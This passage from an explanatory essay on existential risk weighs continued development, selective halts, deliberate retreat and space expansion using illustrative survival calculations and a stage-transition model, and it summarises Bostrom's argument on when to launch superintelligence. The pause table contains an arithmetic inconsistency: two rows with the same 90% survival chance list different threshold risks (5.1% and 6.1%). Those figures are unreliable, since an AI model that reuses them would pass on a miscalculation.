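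Clancy also considers speeding up science to reach safety sooner. If later science will make engineered viruses much less dangerous, faster progress shortens the dangerous period, as it does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The same forecast of a dangerous period can therefore support either speeding up or slowing down, depending on whether the danger would end by itself.

### Retreat as a pause

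Because all these numbers are uncertain, a planner has reason to prefer a choice she can reverse. Continued development leaves both retreat and expansion possible, although each dangerous discovery makes retreat harder because people will remember it. Expansion is difficult to undo once settlements can support themselves, since people on Earth could no longer make everyone give up a technology. A selective halt is the easiest to reverse, because the factories and the people who know how to run them are still there. A deep retreat loses both, so reversing it might be possible, but only after generations of rebuilding, and perhaps without cheap coal.

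Retreat could still serve as a pause before expansion if people used the time to make expansion safer. In the worked example, expanding now gives an 85 percent chance of surviving the transition. A pause improves on this only if the chance of surviving it, multiplied by the chance of surviving the later transition, is above 85 percent.

| Pause before expansion | Chance of surviving the pause | Highest later transition risk that justifies waiting |
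|---|---|---|
| Retreat for 1,000 years | 98% | 13.3% |
| Retreat for 10,000 years | 90% | 5.1% |
| Selective halt for 100 years, with a hazard of 0.02% a year | 98% | 13.3% |
| No halt for 100 years, with a hazard of 0.1% a year | 90% | 6.1% |

The survival curves cross at about 15,300 years. A retreat of that length would be worthwhile only if expansion afterward carried no risk, so no longer retreat could be worthwhile. A century of selective halt lowers the chance of survival as much as a thousand years of retreat. But the halt is more likely to make expansion safer, because engineers could spend the century testing closed ecosystems and defenses, while a farming society emerging from a retreat would first have to rebuild the industry needed for such tests.

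Bostrom makes a related point about when to pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could extend this to 1,400 years by curing aging. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching gives them a longer life expectancy as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

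(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* is below about 97 percent.

When he allows for delay, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime and safety research brings diminishing returns. He expects the fastest progress just after such a system exists but before anyone deploys it, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. If this holds for other technologies, retreat pauses development at the wrong time, when people can learn the least about the danger they will eventually face.

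The 97 percent figure follows from counting only existing people and assuming that success would let them live for 1,400 years. Someone who also counts future generations could accept a much longer delay to make the launch slightly safer. Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work. Expanding into space would not by itself lengthen anyone's life, so his argument gives people alive today no similar reason to accept the risks of that transition.

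### Moving between stages

After a retreat or a collapse, people may return to dangerous technology, possibly several times. We can model this as a chain of stages with a fixed chance of each move between them. From today's perilous stage, humanity might die out, fall back to a preindustrial stage, or settle other planets and then other stars, where we can treat it as safe.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the perilous stage ends in extinction 20 percent of the time, in collapse 30 percent of the time, and in settlement that eventually reaches the stars 50 percent of the time. A preindustrial society has a 90 percent chance of returning to the perilous stage and otherwise dies out. If *P* is the chance of reaching the stars from the perilous stage, then

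*P* = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 × *P*,

so *P* is about 68.5 percent. From the preindustrial stage, the chance is 0.9 × *P*, or about 61.6 percent. Someone who retreats deliberately gives up about seven percentage points, because people have to face the same dangers later and might not get that far.

Scarce fuel and ore could make retreat a much worse choice. If a preindustrial society has only a 50 percent chance of rebuilding, the chance of reaching the stars is 59 percent from today's stage but 29 percent after a retreat. The number of attempts may then matter more than the time available. A society planning to retreat would have a strong reason to leave accessible coal and metal for its successors.

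Retreat improves the odds if people handle the next perilous stage better than this one. Suppose every later attempt has a 70 percent chance of reaching the stars, a 20 percent chance of collapse and a 10 percent chance of extinction, whether the previous society retreated or collapsed. Retreating now would then give a 77 percent chance of eventual success, compared with 73 percent for continuing development.
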